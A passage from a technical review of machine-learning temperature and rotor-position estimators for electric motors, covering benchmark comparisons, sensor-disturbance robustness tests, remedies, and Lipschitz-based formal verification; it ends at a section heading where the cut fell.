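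They tested the models on two driving profiles, seven hours in total, that were not used in training. To tune the models, they divided the remaining sessions into three groups without splitting any session, and spread sessions with similar peak temperatures evenly across the groups. This balance makes the comparison between models fair, but it is a lenient test of any one model because no group is much hotter than the data used for training.

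| Model | Mean absolute error (°C) | Largest error (°C) | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional neural network (earlier work) | 0.85 | 7.04 | 67,000 |
| Small feed-forward neural network | 1.32 | 8.34 | 1,800 |
| Linear regression | 1.46 | 7.47 | 109 |
| Thermal network designed by experts (earlier work) | 1.98 | 6.45 | 46 |
| Support vector regression | 2.75 | 31.99 | 209,000 |
| Nearest neighbours | 4.24 | 12.86 | 221,000 |

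Linear regression did about as well as the small neural network with a fraction of the parameters, and the researchers recommended it as the first choice among the learned models. Beyond about 70 hours of training data, more hours of the same kind of driving on the same motor did little to improve the better models.

The neural network's figures are slightly better than a typical training run would give, because the researchers trained it ten times from different random starting values and reported the best run. A carmaker ships one trained network, so it needs to know how that network performs.

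### Has the error fallen below 1 K?

Liao, Chen and Zhao (2025), in *Parallelizable Complex Neural Dynamics Models for PMSM Temperature Estimation with Hardware Acceleration*, describe a newer network for the same motor, with about 8,000 parameters. It carries an internal state forward in time, and its mathematical form keeps that state from growing without limit. They claim in their conclusion an average root mean square error of less than 1 K, but their results table gives 1.03 K, with a standard deviation of 0.04 K over repeated runs, and a largest error of 5.63 K. The only figure below 1 K in the table, 0.95 K, is for an earlier, larger model by the same group.

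The 2025 result and the older ones come from different tests, as the best model of each study shows. This matters more than the difference between 0.95 and 1.03, which makes little practical difference in a motor.

| | 2020 benchmark | Kirchgässner and colleagues (2021) | Liao and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 139 hours | 185 hours | 185 hours |
| Test data | Two profiles, seven hours | Separate generalization set | Profiles 65 and 72 |
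| Temperatures scored | Magnet | Magnet and three in the stator | Magnet and three in the stator |
| Sampling rate | 2 per second | 2 per second | Averages over 4 seconds |
| Root mean square error | 1.23 K | 1.69 K | 1.03 K |
| Largest error | 7.04 K | 6.02 K | 5.63 K |

The 2020 and 2025 studies may have used the same two test profiles. Liao and colleagues took theirs from an older Paderborn paper, and both studies list the same largest errors, 9.1 and 7.04 K, for two older networks. The studies' scores are still not comparable, because one covers only the magnet and the other averages four temperatures. Liao and colleagues also compare their results with those from 2021, which they copied from the earlier paper. The 2021 results are for the generalization set, and neither paper shows that this set consists of profiles 65 and 72. Part of the apparent improvement from 1.69 to 1.03 K could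 therefore come from easier profiles.

The starting temperature is a bigger problem. Liao and colleagues' network processes data in windows of 128 steps, or about eight and a half minutes, and sets its initial state from the eight preceding temperature measurements. From their description, each new window in the test apparently starts again from temperatures measured on the test bench. A production car has no measured magnet temperature to restart from, so errors could build up over an hour's drive that this test would not show.

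They may also have chosen the model's settings on the test profiles. The best result in their comparison of initial settings, 1.03 ± 0.04, is the same as the final test result. Their figure is best read as the accuracy of short forecasts that start from a known temperature on one familiar motor.

### Errors near the temperature limit

Suppose a temperature model is 1 °C off for 95 percent of a test and 8 °C too low during the hottest 5 percent. Its mean error of 1.35 °C would rank it among the best models in the 2020 benchmark, even though it would let the magnets overheat.

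Averaging over several temperatures also hides errors. If the mean squared error is 4 K² for the magnet and 0.1 K² for each of three stator temperatures, the average is 1.08 K², almost exactly what Liao and colleagues report. The magnet estimate would then typically be off by 2 K. Their errors may well be more evenly spread, but rotor temperatures tend to be harder to estimate. In the study of the 190-kilowatt motor, the mean squared error was about six times as large for the rotor as for the stator. The largest error of *OLTEM*, a hybrid model tested on the Paderborn data, is between 4.3 and 8.2 °C, depending on the component.

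For the control unit, the useful number is the largest underestimate at high temperature. If $\vartheta$ is the true temperature and $\hat\vartheta$ the estimate, the control unit has to start cutting power at an estimated temperature of at most

$$\hat\vartheta_{\text{derate}} = \vartheta_{\text{limit}} - \max(\vartheta - \hat\vartheta)$$

where the maximum covers all conditions near the limit. For an illustrative limit of 150 °C, the linear regression's largest error of 7.47 °C means starting at about 142.5 °C. Its mean error would have suggested 148.5 °C. The published maxima are absolute values, so an engineer has to assume that the worst error was an underestimate. A maximum from seven hours of driving can also only grow with further testing.

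In the 2020 benchmark, the researchers gave high temperatures up to three times the weight of low ones in training to shift errors away from high temperatures. The effect was subtle, and they wrote that a proper test would need recordings with more variation in temperature.

A restart alone can cause a large underestimate of rotor temperature. Kirchgässner and colleagues' thermal neural network needs an initial temperature, and they suggest using the ambient temperature when the model runs in a vehicle. When they deliberately started it from wrong values, the rotor estimate took up to 45 minutes to come within 10 °C of the true temperature. They find this acceptable because they consider a badly wrong start unlikely. But if a driver stops for ten minutes after a fast motorway run, the magnets are still hot at restart, and an estimate that begins at ambient temperature is far too low. Storing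 the last estimate and the time of the stop would largely solve the problem, and a test plan should include such restarts.

Other estimators need the same breakdown. In *Neural Networks based Speed-Torque Estimators for Induction Motors and Performance Metrics*, Verma, Henwood and colleagues (2020) found that standard machine-learning scores can be misleading for networks that estimate speed and torque. They therefore added electrical-engineering measures and tested fast-changing and nearly steady operation separately. The equivalent for the rotor-position model would be to report the signed angle error for each combination of speed and load, with separate figures for acceleration and load steps.

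### Other motors and ageing

All the Paderborn results, from 2020 to 2025, come from one prototype motor. Production motors differ slightly in magnet strength, winding resistance and how well heat escapes from the windings. The 2020 benchmark left open whether a learned model would work on another motor, even one from the same manufacturer, because nobody had recorded the data needed to test this. In 2021 Kirchgässner and colleagues wrote that a trained model can be transferred to a similarly manufactured system, but they did not test it. The study of the 190-kilowatt motor likewise lists generalisation to other motor types as an advantage of machine learning, though its data come from a single prototype.

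One motor is very weak evidence about a production line. If $n$ randomly chosen motors all pass a test, we can be 95 percent confident that at least a share $0.05^{1/n}$ of all motors would pass. This share is 5 percent for one motor and 74 percent for ten, and reaching 95 percent takes 59 motors. A prototype is not randomly chosen from production, so its result is even weaker evidence.

Carmakers can use fewer motors by choosing them from the extremes of the manufacturing tolerances instead of at random, and by varying the motor's parameters in simulation. The rule about whole drives then also applies to whole motors, so no data from the test motors is used in training. ZF is well placed to have results from such tests because its TempAI temperature model is in series production, but it has not published any.

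None of these studies tested an aged motor. The 185 hours of Paderborn data correspond to about 9,000 kilometres at an average of 50 kilometres per hour, which is early in a car's life. As a motor ages, its magnets can lose some of their flux and deposits can restrict its cooling. A temperature model trained on new motors would probably underestimate the temperature of a motor with deteriorated cooling, because the same load would heat it more. Engineers could simulate ageing on the bench, for example by throttling the coolant flow or fitting a partly demagnetised rotor, and then repeat the undisturbed test with the model unchanged.

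## Which input disturbances are tested, and what did the tests find?

Once a model is accurate on clean recordings, engineers replay them with deliberate errors in the inputs, such as a slightly high current reading or a late measurement.

The engineer first chooses a disturbance, such as an offset, and sets its range from sensor data sheets or, if none covers the fault, by judging what could plausibly happen. A script applies the disturbance to the recorded inputs at several sizes and runs the model on each altered copy. It then compares every estimated angle with the true one and calculates the share within the tolerance. Scholz and colleagues required at least 95 percent of samples to be within 3 degrees. The motor doesn't have to run during the test, so engineers can easily repeat it after each change to the network, but the recorded currents don't react to a wrong estimate as they would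 in a running drive.

### The seven disturbances

Scholz and colleagues applied seven disturbances to the currents and voltages input to the rotor-position model. They do not name a cause for each disturbance, so the last column gives typical causes.

| Disturbance | Tested range | What the script does | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 0.95 to 1.05 | Multiplies the input | Sensor sensitivity that shifts with temperature |
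| Bias | −0.667 to 0.667, no unit | Adds a constant | Drift of the sensor's zero point |
| Gaussian noise | Standard deviation up to 0.0133, no unit | Adds a random value to each sample | Electronic noise, interference from the inverter |
| Time shift | 0 to 8 steps | Shifts the currents or voltages in time | Filtering, late processing |
| Short fault | −0.1 to 0.1, no unit | Adds a value briefly | Voltage spike, loose contact |
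| Omission | 1 to 4 steps, on 1% of the data | Sets the input to zero | Lost sample |
| Constant fault | 1 to 8 steps, on 1% of the data | Holds the input at one value | Converter or software that stops updating |

Scholz and colleagues took the ranges for gain, bias and noise from typical specifications of current sensors, citing an Infineon sensor for industrial applications as an example. They assumed the other four ranges.

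The missing units make the bias test hard to judge. An offset of 0.667 amperes would be negligible beside the 300 amperes of a traction motor, but it could exceed the signal in a small motor loaded with 0.004 newton-metres, which may need only a few tenths of an ampere. If the developers scaled the inputs to lie between −1 and 1 before training, which is common, the offset is two-thirds of the largest possible reading, far more than any working sensor would produce. The inputs may have been scaled, since 0.667 and 0.0133 look like round numbers divided by a common factor (2 and 0.04 divided by 3, for instance), but this is a guess.

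The table in the white paper gives one range for all inputs, but an engineer can't use a current sensor's data sheet to justify a range for voltages. The voltages in the robustness analysis are the controller's own commands, which no sensor measures. Their main error comes from the inverter, which loses some voltage across its transistors and in the short pauses between switching one transistor off and the next one on. An engineer would have to derive a separate range for that error.

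### The results

Over 95 percent of estimates stayed within 3 degrees under gain errors, Gaussian noise, short faults, omissions and constant faults. The model was less robust to bias and time shift. In the robustness section, Scholz and colleagues write only that bias "may impact model performance", but in discussing run-time monitors they treat both bias and time shift as disturbances that can violate the requirement within the stated range.

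The published results are curves, one for each disturbance, with no table of values. Each curve shows the percentage of estimates with a position error below 3 degrees. Its value at zero disturbance is the model's pass rate on clean data, so the effect of the disturbance is how far the curve falls from there. A model that starts at 96 percent can degrade very little before it fails, far less than one that starts at 99.9 percent.

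The white paper is inconsistent about gain. One passage lists it among the disturbances that the model withstands at every level tested, and the next paragraph lists it among those that degrade its performance as they grow. Both could be true if the model withstands gain disturbances within 5 percent but degrades beyond that, since Scholz and colleagues also tested values outside the stated ranges.

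### Why noise is harmless and an offset is not

Much of this pattern comes from geometry. At constant speed and load, the two currents form a vector of fixed length that turns with the rotor, and the two voltages form another. An estimator in effect infers the rotor angle from the directions of these vectors, so an error that changes a vector's direction does more harm than one that changes only its length.

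Multiplying both components of a vector by 1.05 lengthens it without changing its direction. If the tester scales all four inputs by the same factor, the equations of a surface-magnet motor therefore give exactly the same angle. Scaling only the currents affects a conventional estimator in the same way as a 5 percent error in the inductance. The formula by Zhou and colleagues then gives an angle error of $0.05\, L_q i_q / \lambda$, which reaches 3 degrees only when $L_q i_q$ is about as large as the magnet flux $\lambda$. This requires a heavy load, and the test motor ran only under light loads.

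An offset acts differently. Adding a constant $b$ to one component displaces the whole circle that the tip of the arrow traces. If the arrow has length $A$, its direction is now wrong by up to about

$$\delta_{\max} \approx \frac{b}{A} \text{ radians}$$

and the error swings from positive to negative and back once per electrical cycle. Three degrees is 0.052 radians, so an offset of up to 5.2 percent of the arrow's length causes no failures. Above that, the pass rate drops steeply. At 6 percent only about two-thirds of the samples are within 3 degrees, and at 10 percent only about one-third.

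The same geometry shows that the largest bias in the table is a much harsher test than the largest noise. For 95 percent of samples to stay within 3 degrees, the arrow must be at least 0.5 units long under that noise and at least 12.7 units long under that bias, whatever the unit is. A signal between those lengths passes the noise test and fails the bias test. The rotor-position model combines two arrows and may not follow this geometry exactly, but its results are what one would expect from any estimator tested over these ranges, so they are weak evidence that the network is unusually tolerant of noise or unusually sensitive to offsets.

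Offsets matter most when the signal is small. An offset of 1 ampere can rotate a 300-ampere current vector by 0.2 degrees and a 10-ampere vector by 5.7 degrees. The motor produces little torque at 10 amperes, which partly limits the effect of the larger angle error. Voltage offsets have the most effect at low speed, where the magnets induce little voltage. Engineers should therefore report offset results separately for light load and for the lowest speed at which the model is used.

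### The effect of a delay

If the inputs arrive late, even a perfect network returns an old angle. For a motor with $p$ pole pairs turning at $n$ revolutions per minute, a delay of $k$ samples at a sampling rate of $f_s$ causes an electrical angle error of

$$\Delta\theta = 360^\circ \cdot p \cdot \frac{n}{60} \cdot \frac{k}{f_s}$$

At 6000 revolutions per minute and an illustrative 10,000 samples a second, the shaft turns 3.6 degrees during a delay of one sample. The error in electrical degrees is the shaft error multiplied by the number of pole pairs, so it is 14.4 degrees for a motor with four pole pairs. A delay of one sample already exceeds the tolerance, even if the tolerance refers to the shaft angle. The largest shift in the tests, eight samples, would make that motor's electrical angle wrong by 115 degrees, which is enough to reverse the torque.

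The outcome depends on the sampling rate and the number of pole pairs, neither of which Scholz and colleagues state. At 100,000 samples a second and with one pole pair, the same eight-sample shift would be only 2.9 degrees, and a perfect network would pass. Scholz and colleagues write that they analysed time shifts at sampling intervals longer than usual in real systems, so each step in their test was a longer delay than one step in a car would be. A limit in microseconds would be more useful than one in steps. For the four-pole-pair motor at 6000 revolutions per minute, 3 degrees corresponds to 21 microseconds.

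It is also unclear whether the script delayed the voltages along with the currents. If it did, the estimate lags by the full delay. Delaying only the currents would barely affect a conventional estimator at light load, because most of the information about the angle is then in the voltages.

A constant delay is less of a problem than it appears from these numbers. Every drive has one, and the control software can correct for it by adding the angle the rotor turns during the delay. The dangerous delays are those that change after training, for example because a software update adds a stronger filter to the current signal or a busy processor sometimes runs the network one cycle late. A test plan should include occasional late samples as well as the uniform shift that Scholz and colleagues applied.

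### Brief faults on one percent of the data

The model did well on omissions and constant faults, but it could hardly have failed those tests because the script altered only about 1 percent of the samples. If the network computes each angle from the current sample alone, the disturbances can change at most about 1 percent of its estimates and lower the pass rate by at most about one percentage point. A model with 97 percent of its estimates in tolerance would stay above 95 percent even if every disturbed estimate was wrong.

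Omissions would probably make nearly every disturbed estimate wrong if the script zeroed all four inputs at once. A network without memory always returns the same angle for four zeros, and a fixed angle is within 3 degrees of a spinning rotor's angle only 1.7 percent of the time. The white paper doesn't say whether the script zeroed the inputs all at once or one at a time. Zeroing one would leave the network three inputs from which to estimate the angle.

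The table in the white paper gives the 1 percent limit only for omissions and constant faults, but Scholz and colleagues write in their discussion of monitors that short faults also affected about 1 percent of the test data. Three of the five passes therefore came from tests on data that was about 99 percent undisturbed.

In two pairs of tests, the disturbance that the model "withstands" is a brief or weak version of one that it does not. Holding an input for one step gives the network the same value as delaying it by one step, yet the model passes the constant-fault test and has trouble with the time shift. The model also passes the short-fault test but has trouble with a bias, although both add a value to the input. The short fault was also smaller, at most 0.1 compared with 0.667 for the bias.

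A network that uses a window of past samples would face a harder test, because one bad sample stays in its input for as long as the window lasts. If the window holds $w$ samples and each fault lasts $m$, the share of affected estimates is up to

$$1\% \times \frac{m + w - 1}{m}$$

as long as the faults are far enough apart. With a window of 16 samples, this is 4.75 percent for omissions of four steps and 16 percent for single-step omissions, which could fail the model. Scholz and colleagues do not give the length of the network's window, if it has one.

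Engineers should measure accuracy under a fault using only the estimates that the fault can affect. For example, if omissions affect 1 percent of a memoryless network's estimates and reduce the overall share within tolerance from 99 to 98.2 percent, only about a fifth of the affected estimates are within tolerance. Engineers should also record the largest error during each fault and the time the estimate takes to recover, since these determine the effect on torque. *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, by Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), treats noise at a single time step separately from noise at every step, for networks that estimate battery charge and the remaining life of equipment. The sustained noise has the larger cumulative effect.

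The white paper's positive results are therefore limited to gain errors of up to 5 percent and weak Gaussian noise, the two tests the model passed with the disturbance applied to the whole dataset.

### Combinations and the worst case

Scholz and colleagues apparently applied the disturbances one at a time. In a car they occur together. For example, a hot current sensor can have a shifted zero point, a changed sensitivity and more noise at once. If each of two disturbances adds 2 degrees of error, a model could pass both tests and still fail when the disturbances are combined.

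Gain errors show how much depends on the combination. A real sensor error enters before the Clarke transform, and each phase has its own sensor. If the sensors on phases $a$ and $b$ have relative gain errors $g_a$ and $g_b$, and the software infers the third current from these two, the direction of the current arrow is wrong by about

$$\delta \approx \frac{g_a - g_b}{\sqrt{3}}\left[\tfrac{1}{2} - \cos(2\varphi - 120^\circ)\right] \text{ radians}$$

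where $\varphi$ is the arrow's true direction. When both sensors read 5 percent high, the error is zero. When only the first does, the error swings between about −0.8 and +2.4 degrees twice per electrical cycle. When one reads 5 percent high and the other 5 percent low, the error peaks at about 5 degrees. All three cases lie within a sensor tolerance of 5 percent, and a test that multiplies every input by the same number covers only the harmless one.

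The number of runs needed to test every combination grows quickly. Seven disturbances at five sizes each give 78,125 combinations, and varying the sensors separately would add more. Testing every pair takes only 525 runs and would find many of the bad interactions, but not those that occur only when three or more disturbances combine.

Engineers can also search for bad combinations directly. A neural network is differentiable, so software can calculate how the error would change if each input rose slightly. The fast gradient sign method then moves every input by a fixed small amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that increases the error:

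$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $\ell$ is the error. A stronger version repeats the calculation in smaller steps. Researchers call the resulting inputs adversarial examples because an attacker could use them, but the search is just as useful when there is no attacker.

Sources disagree on whether such searches suit industrial sensors. Windmann and colleagues argue that adversarial disturbances rarely occur naturally, so they test realistic sensor faults instead. Slides from a 2024 AAAI tutorial, *Advances in Robust Time-Series ML*, present worst-case search as relevant to natural disturbances too. Worst-case search also needs adapting to time series, since most attack algorithms were developed for images. *Security of Time Series Machine Learning* (2025), from CySER's university summer workshop, describes most of these algorithms as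 inefficient or inapplicable for time series, which have fast oscillations and sharp peaks.

For a motor, engineers can meet both objections by limiting the search to errors that sensors can produce. An unrestricted search may raise one sample and lower the next in a pattern that no drifting sensor would follow. A restricted search could adjust just five numbers, a gain and an offset for each of two current sensors and one common delay, and hold each constant throughout a recording. It would quickly find the opposed gain errors above, but it can miss a worse combination, so its result is only a lower limit on the worst error.

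### Other tests of motor and industrial models

*Robustness of Neural Networks used in Electrical Motor Time-Series*, by Verma and Gupta (2022), has a wider scope than the white paper. They trained several kinds of network, from simple linear and convolutional ones to Transformers, and analysed them under perturbations. The tasks include estimating speed, torque and temperature, and detecting faults. They point out that noise from the sensors, the surroundings and the motor itself affects a network both in training and in use. A manufacturer who trains on a quiet test bench and deploys in a noisy vehicle therefore has a different problem from one whose training data already contains the vehicle's noise.

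Which disturbances matter most also depends on the task. A rotor warms over minutes, so a delay of eight samples is irrelevant to a temperature model. A gain error hardly affects a rotor angle but can cause a large temperature error, because the heat produced in a winding grows with the square of the current. If a sensor reads 5 percent low, a model calculates almost 10 percent too little heat. For a winding that is 80 °C hotter than the coolant, the estimate is then nearly 8 °C too low, which matches the largest error in some tests without any disturbance. Carmakers therefore can't assume that the disturbances the white paper lists as harmless are also harmless to other virtual sensors.

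Windmann and colleagues provide the broadest comparison of network designs under sensor faults. They trained more than 10,000 models on six industrial datasets, including electricity consumption and water treatment, to forecast the next 30 time steps from the previous 90. They disturbed a tenth of the sensors in ten ways. Drift, noise, a weakening signal, a frozen sensor and missing data resemble the disturbances in the motor tests. The others include single outliers and a sampling rate that temporarily rises or falls.

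| Model | Error on clean data | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear (a simple linear model) | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Informer | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| Transformer | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| RIMs (recurrent) | 0.39 | 0.59 |
| Multi-layer perceptron | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Convolutional network | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| GRU (recurrent) | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| LSTM (recurrent) | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| Mamba | 0.72 | 0.52 |

The error is the mean squared error on standardised data, averaged over the datasets. A robustness score near 1 means the disturbances did little harm. DLinear, the most accurate model, has the lowest robustness score. The recurrent networks, which carry information forward from one time step to the next, have the highest scores. Windmann and colleagues suggest that these networks give more weight to recent samples and so recover from earlier disturbances.

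The score measures relative decline, and DLinear starts from about half the LSTM's error, so the LSTM's better score is not enough reason for a carmaker to prefer it to a linear model. If each model's decline were spread evenly over ten disturbances, each disturbance would raise DLinear's error from 0.26 to about 0.29 and the LSTM's from 0.50 to about 0.52, and DLinear would still be far more accurate. If a single disturbance caused the whole decline, DLinear's error would rise to about 0.94 and the LSTM's to 0.78, making the LSTM more accurate. The scores also vary so much between datasets, by 0.25 for DLinear and 0.34 for the LSTM, that the ranking may not hold for a new dataset.

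Irregular sampling did not harm DLinear on the water-treatment data, but time shift was one of the rotor-position model's two weaknesses. The water plant's sensors measure a slowly changing process once per second, while a motor can turn through a large part of an electrical cycle between two samples. General benchmarks can suggest which faults to consider, but the severity of each fault has to be determined from the application.

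### Can better training remove the weaknesses?

Scholz and colleagues propose training data with added offsets, adversarial training, ensembles and regularisation as remedies for bias. They do not report trying any of these, so it is unknown whether the rotor-position model would pass with them.

Adding offsets to the training data is the most direct remedy. The developer copies recordings, shifts the currents by various amounts and keeps the true angle unchanged, so the network learns to give the same answer despite the offset. But this works only if the network can distinguish an offset from a real current. A single sample isn't enough, because a reading of 5.5 amperes could be a true 5.5 or a true 5 plus an offset of 0.5. Over a whole electrical cycle, a current without an offset averages to zero, so a nonzero average reveals the offset. At 6000 revolutions per minute with four pole pairs,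 a cycle lasts 2.5 milliseconds, or 25 samples at the illustrative rate. A network whose input covers only a few samples would gain little from the extra training data and could lose accuracy on clean inputs.

Adversarial training adds the worst disturbances that a search can find to the training data. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, by Krishan, Mohapatra and colleagues (2024), reports that such defences reduced the root mean square error by 72 percent on electricity data and 95 percent on hard-disk failure data. Large percentage reductions are easier to reach when the attack has first made the error very large, and neither dataset resembles motor data. For the rotor-position model, the important figures would be the remaining error in degrees and the change in accuracy on clean inputs.

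An ensemble averages the estimates of several separately trained networks. If each of $N$ networks has an error variance of $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Averaging removes only the part of the error that differs between networks. A sensor offset affects all the networks and tends to push their estimates in the same direction. If their errors have a correlation of 0.9, averaging five networks reduces the typical error by 4 percent and takes five times the computation. Ensembles are therefore the least promising of the four remedies for bias.

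Regularisation means restricting a network during training so that it doesn't fit accidental detail. In slides from the Toulouse AI institute ANITI, Ducoffe (2024) describes one form, which constrains the network's weights to limit its Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a change in the input can grow on its way to the output. She presents such training as a balance between accuracy and stability. In a rotor-position model, an input arrow of length $A$ traces a circle of radius $A$ as the rotor turns, while the sine and cosine outputs must trace a circle of radius 1, so the network must amplify changes by at least $1/A$ to follow the rotor. Regularisation can remove sensitivity beyond what this requires, but at light load, where $A$ is small, much of the sensitivity to offsets has to remain.

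None of these methods removes the error from an unknown delay. A classification network should often give the same answer when a signal shifts slightly in time, and *The robustness in deep learning*, an article on time-series networks, describes a way to map all shifted versions of a signal to one point. This mapping would not suit a rotor-position model, because a different rotor angle also shifts the current, and the mapping would erase that difference.

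Other researchers clean the signals before the estimator uses them. *Neural speed–torque estimator for induction motors in the presence of measurement noise* combines an estimator with a second network that removes noise, and trains both on a large amount of simulated data and a small amount of real data. *Can GANs Recover Faults in Electrical Motor Sensors?*, by Verma, Henwood and colleagues (2022), uses generative networks to reconstruct the signal of a faulty sensor. Both methods add another learned model that needs validation. They also take time to run, and delaying the currents by more than about 20 microseconds would exceed the angle tolerance of the four-pole-pair motor unless the software corrects for the delay.

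The simplest fix for current sensor offsets requires no machine learning. No current flows while the inverter is off, so the sensor's reading is its offset, which the software can subtract before the car moves off. The network then only has to handle the drift that builds up during a drive. This drift may be much smaller than the range in the white paper, and engineers can measure it by checking the zero reading again after a long, hot run.

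## Can the largest possible error be proved instead of sampled?

A proof can set an upper limit on the largest error for a stated set of inputs, such as every current reading within 2 percent of a recorded one. It shows by calculation that no input in the set can push the output beyond a certain bound. A perturbation test covers only the disturbed inputs a script generates, and even a directed search for the worst case gives only a lower limit on the largest error.

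Techniques of this kind are called formal methods, and the standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) covers their use on neural networks. It describes a workflow in which engineers write the network as a mathematical function, state the requirement in mathematical terms and run a tool that returns a proof, a counterexample (a specific input that breaks the requirement) or an inconclusive result. An inconclusive result often means that the tool's bound was too loose to settle the question.

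A requirement can be local, covering inputs close to a single recorded sample, or global, covering every possible input. ISO/IEC note that local requirements are easier to specify but that their guarantees do not extend to other samples. Engineers can also ask an open question, such as how large a current offset can get before the angle error exceeds 3 degrees.

### A network small enough to check by hand

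Many networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a function that passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a ReLU network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

$$h_1 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 + x_2), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\ 2x_1 - x_2), \qquad y = h_1 - h_2$$

For $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = 0.5$, the hidden values are 2.5 and 1.5, and the output is 1. Suppose each input may be wrong by up to 0.1. Interval arithmetic carries the lowest and highest possible values through the network one step at a time:

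| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| $x_2$ | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| $h_1$ | 1.8 + 0.4 = 2.2 | 2.2 + 0.6 = 2.8 |
| $h_2$ | 1.8 − 0.6 = 1.2 | 2.2 − 0.4 = 1.8 |
| $y$ | 2.2 − 1.8 = 0.4 | 2.8 − 1.2 = 1.6 |

The output therefore changes by at most 0.6. This bound is safe because each interval contains every value the quantity can take, but it is loose. An output of 0.4 would need $x_1$ to be 0.9 in the first neuron and 1.1 in the second at the same time. Both neurons stay positive over the whole range, so the output is $2x_2$, which lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The true largest change is 0.2, a third of the bound.

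If the requirement allowed a change of 0.5, the network would meet it but the interval calculation would be inconclusive. Splitting the range of $x_1$ in half and repeating the calculation for each half gives an output between 0.6 and 1.4 both times, which is enough for a proof. However, the number of cases doubles with each additional input that is split. Halving the ranges of four inputs gives 16 cases, but a network that reads 16 samples of four signals has 64 inputs, and halving all of their ranges gives about 18 billion billion cases.

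### How sensitive may the rotor-position model be?

A Lipschitz bound describes the whole network with one number, $L$. For any two inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$\|f(x') - f(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|$$

where the bars denote the length of a vector. An engineer can turn this around and calculate the largest $L$ that a requirement permits.

The outputs of the rotor-position model, a sine and a cosine, form an arrow of length 1. Moving the tip of that arrow by less than $\sin 3^\circ = 0.0523$ can't turn it by more than 3 degrees. If each of the four inputs may be wrong by up to $b$, the input vector changes by at most $\sqrt{4b^2} = 2b$, so the 3-degree tolerance is certain to hold if

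$$L \le \frac{0.0523}{2b}$$

The disturbance ranges that Scholz and colleagues tested, which have no units, give these limits:

| Disturbance on all four inputs | Largest change $b$ | Largest permitted $L$ |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.667 | 0.039 |
| Short fault | 0.1 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian noise up to three standard deviations | 0.04 | 0.66 |

Gaussian noise has no largest value, so a proof has to stop somewhere. Three standard deviations leave out about one value in 370.

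But to follow the rotor, the network needs an $L$ of at least $1/R$, where $R$ is the radius of the circle that the four inputs trace as the rotor turns. If the developers scaled the inputs so that the current and voltage arrows are each at most 1 unit long, $R$ is at most 1.41 and $L$ must be at least 0.71, which is more than any value in the table permits. With that scaling, no accurate rotor-position network could pass a Lipschitz proof for these disturbances.

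More generally, the proof can succeed only if $b$ is below about 2.6 percent of $R$. This limit partly reflects a real weakness, since one sample isn't enough to tell whether an offset or a different rotor angle has shifted the inputs. But it is needlessly strict for gain errors. Scaling all four inputs by 1.05 hardly changes the angle, but the Lipschitz calculation assumes that a change of that size could act in the worst direction. Under that assumption, $L$ could be at most $1.05/R$, barely above the minimum the network needs.

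### Calculating L

The quickest way to bound $L$ is to multiply the layers' largest amplification factors. In the small network, the first layer can lengthen a change by a factor of 2.83 and the second by 1.41, which gives $L \le 4$. This bound is higher than the true value of 2.24 because the first layer amplifies changes in $x_1$ most, and the second layer cancels those changes when both neurons are active.

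Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, obtain a tighter bound by considering all layers together. When the input of a ReLU neuron changes by $\Delta v$, its output changes by some $\Delta h$ in the same direction and by no more than $\Delta v$. This gives one inequality per neuron:

$$\Delta h\,(\Delta v - \Delta h) \ge 0$$

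The method multiplies each inequality by a non-negative weight and adds the results. It then searches for the weights that give the smallest $\rho$ for which the sum guarantees $\|\Delta y\|^2 \le \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$. The bound is $L = \sqrt{\rho}$. This search is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle efficiently, at least for networks of moderate size.

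The small network can be solved by hand. By symmetry, both neurons get the same weight $t$, and the guarantee holds if $t > 1$ and $\rho$ is at least $4t$ and at least $t^2/(t-1)$. The best choice is $t = 4/3$, which gives $\rho = 16/3$ and $L \le 2.31$. This bound is 3 percent above the true value, compared with 79 percent for the product of the layers.

Fazlyab and colleagues also describe a more elaborate version that links pairs of neurons, and they report that its bounds nearly coincide with a lower limit on the true constant. But the additional inequality is not always true. It requires

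$$(\Delta v_1 - \Delta v_2)(\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2) \ge (\Delta h_1 - \Delta h_2)^2$$

Suppose one ReLU neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's rises from −1 to 0. Both inputs rise by 1, but the first neuron's output rises by 1 while the second's stays at 0, so the inequality would require 0 to be at least 1. An engineer who needs a guarantee should use the version with one weight per neuron.

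### Networks with feedback

An input error can affect many later estimates if the network has feedback, as the position estimator in one of MathWorks' examples does. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation* (Hamelbeck and Schiffer, 2025) extends the semidefinite method to recurrent networks. It "unrolls" the network by writing out each time step as another layer, then applies the version with one weight per neuron to the result. The starting state counts as an input, so the bound also covers a wrong initial value.

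They tested the method on 100 networks that predict water levels in three simulated tanks. To see how loose the bound was, they compared it with the highest sensitivity that a gradient-based search could find. The bound was less than 1 percent higher for a single time step and about 30 percent higher for long sequences of up to 100 steps. An engineer could accept that margin in many designs.

Hamelbeck and Schiffer also estimated the sensitivity from 10 million random pairs of inputs. This estimate was always lower than the result of the directed search, and the gap widened as sequences grew longer. They warn that such sampling can make a model look less sensitive than it is. A motor test that adds random noise to recordings has the same problem, because random noise very rarely forms the worst sequence.

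Sensitivity was highest for short sequences, in which the starting state still matters. This is relevant to a temperature model that has to guess the magnet temperature after a restart. The method also requires the network to be stable, so that the effect of an old error fades. Hamelbeck and Schiffer enforced this stability during training. For an unstable network, the bound can grow without limit as the sequence gets longer.

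### Reachability analysis with star sets

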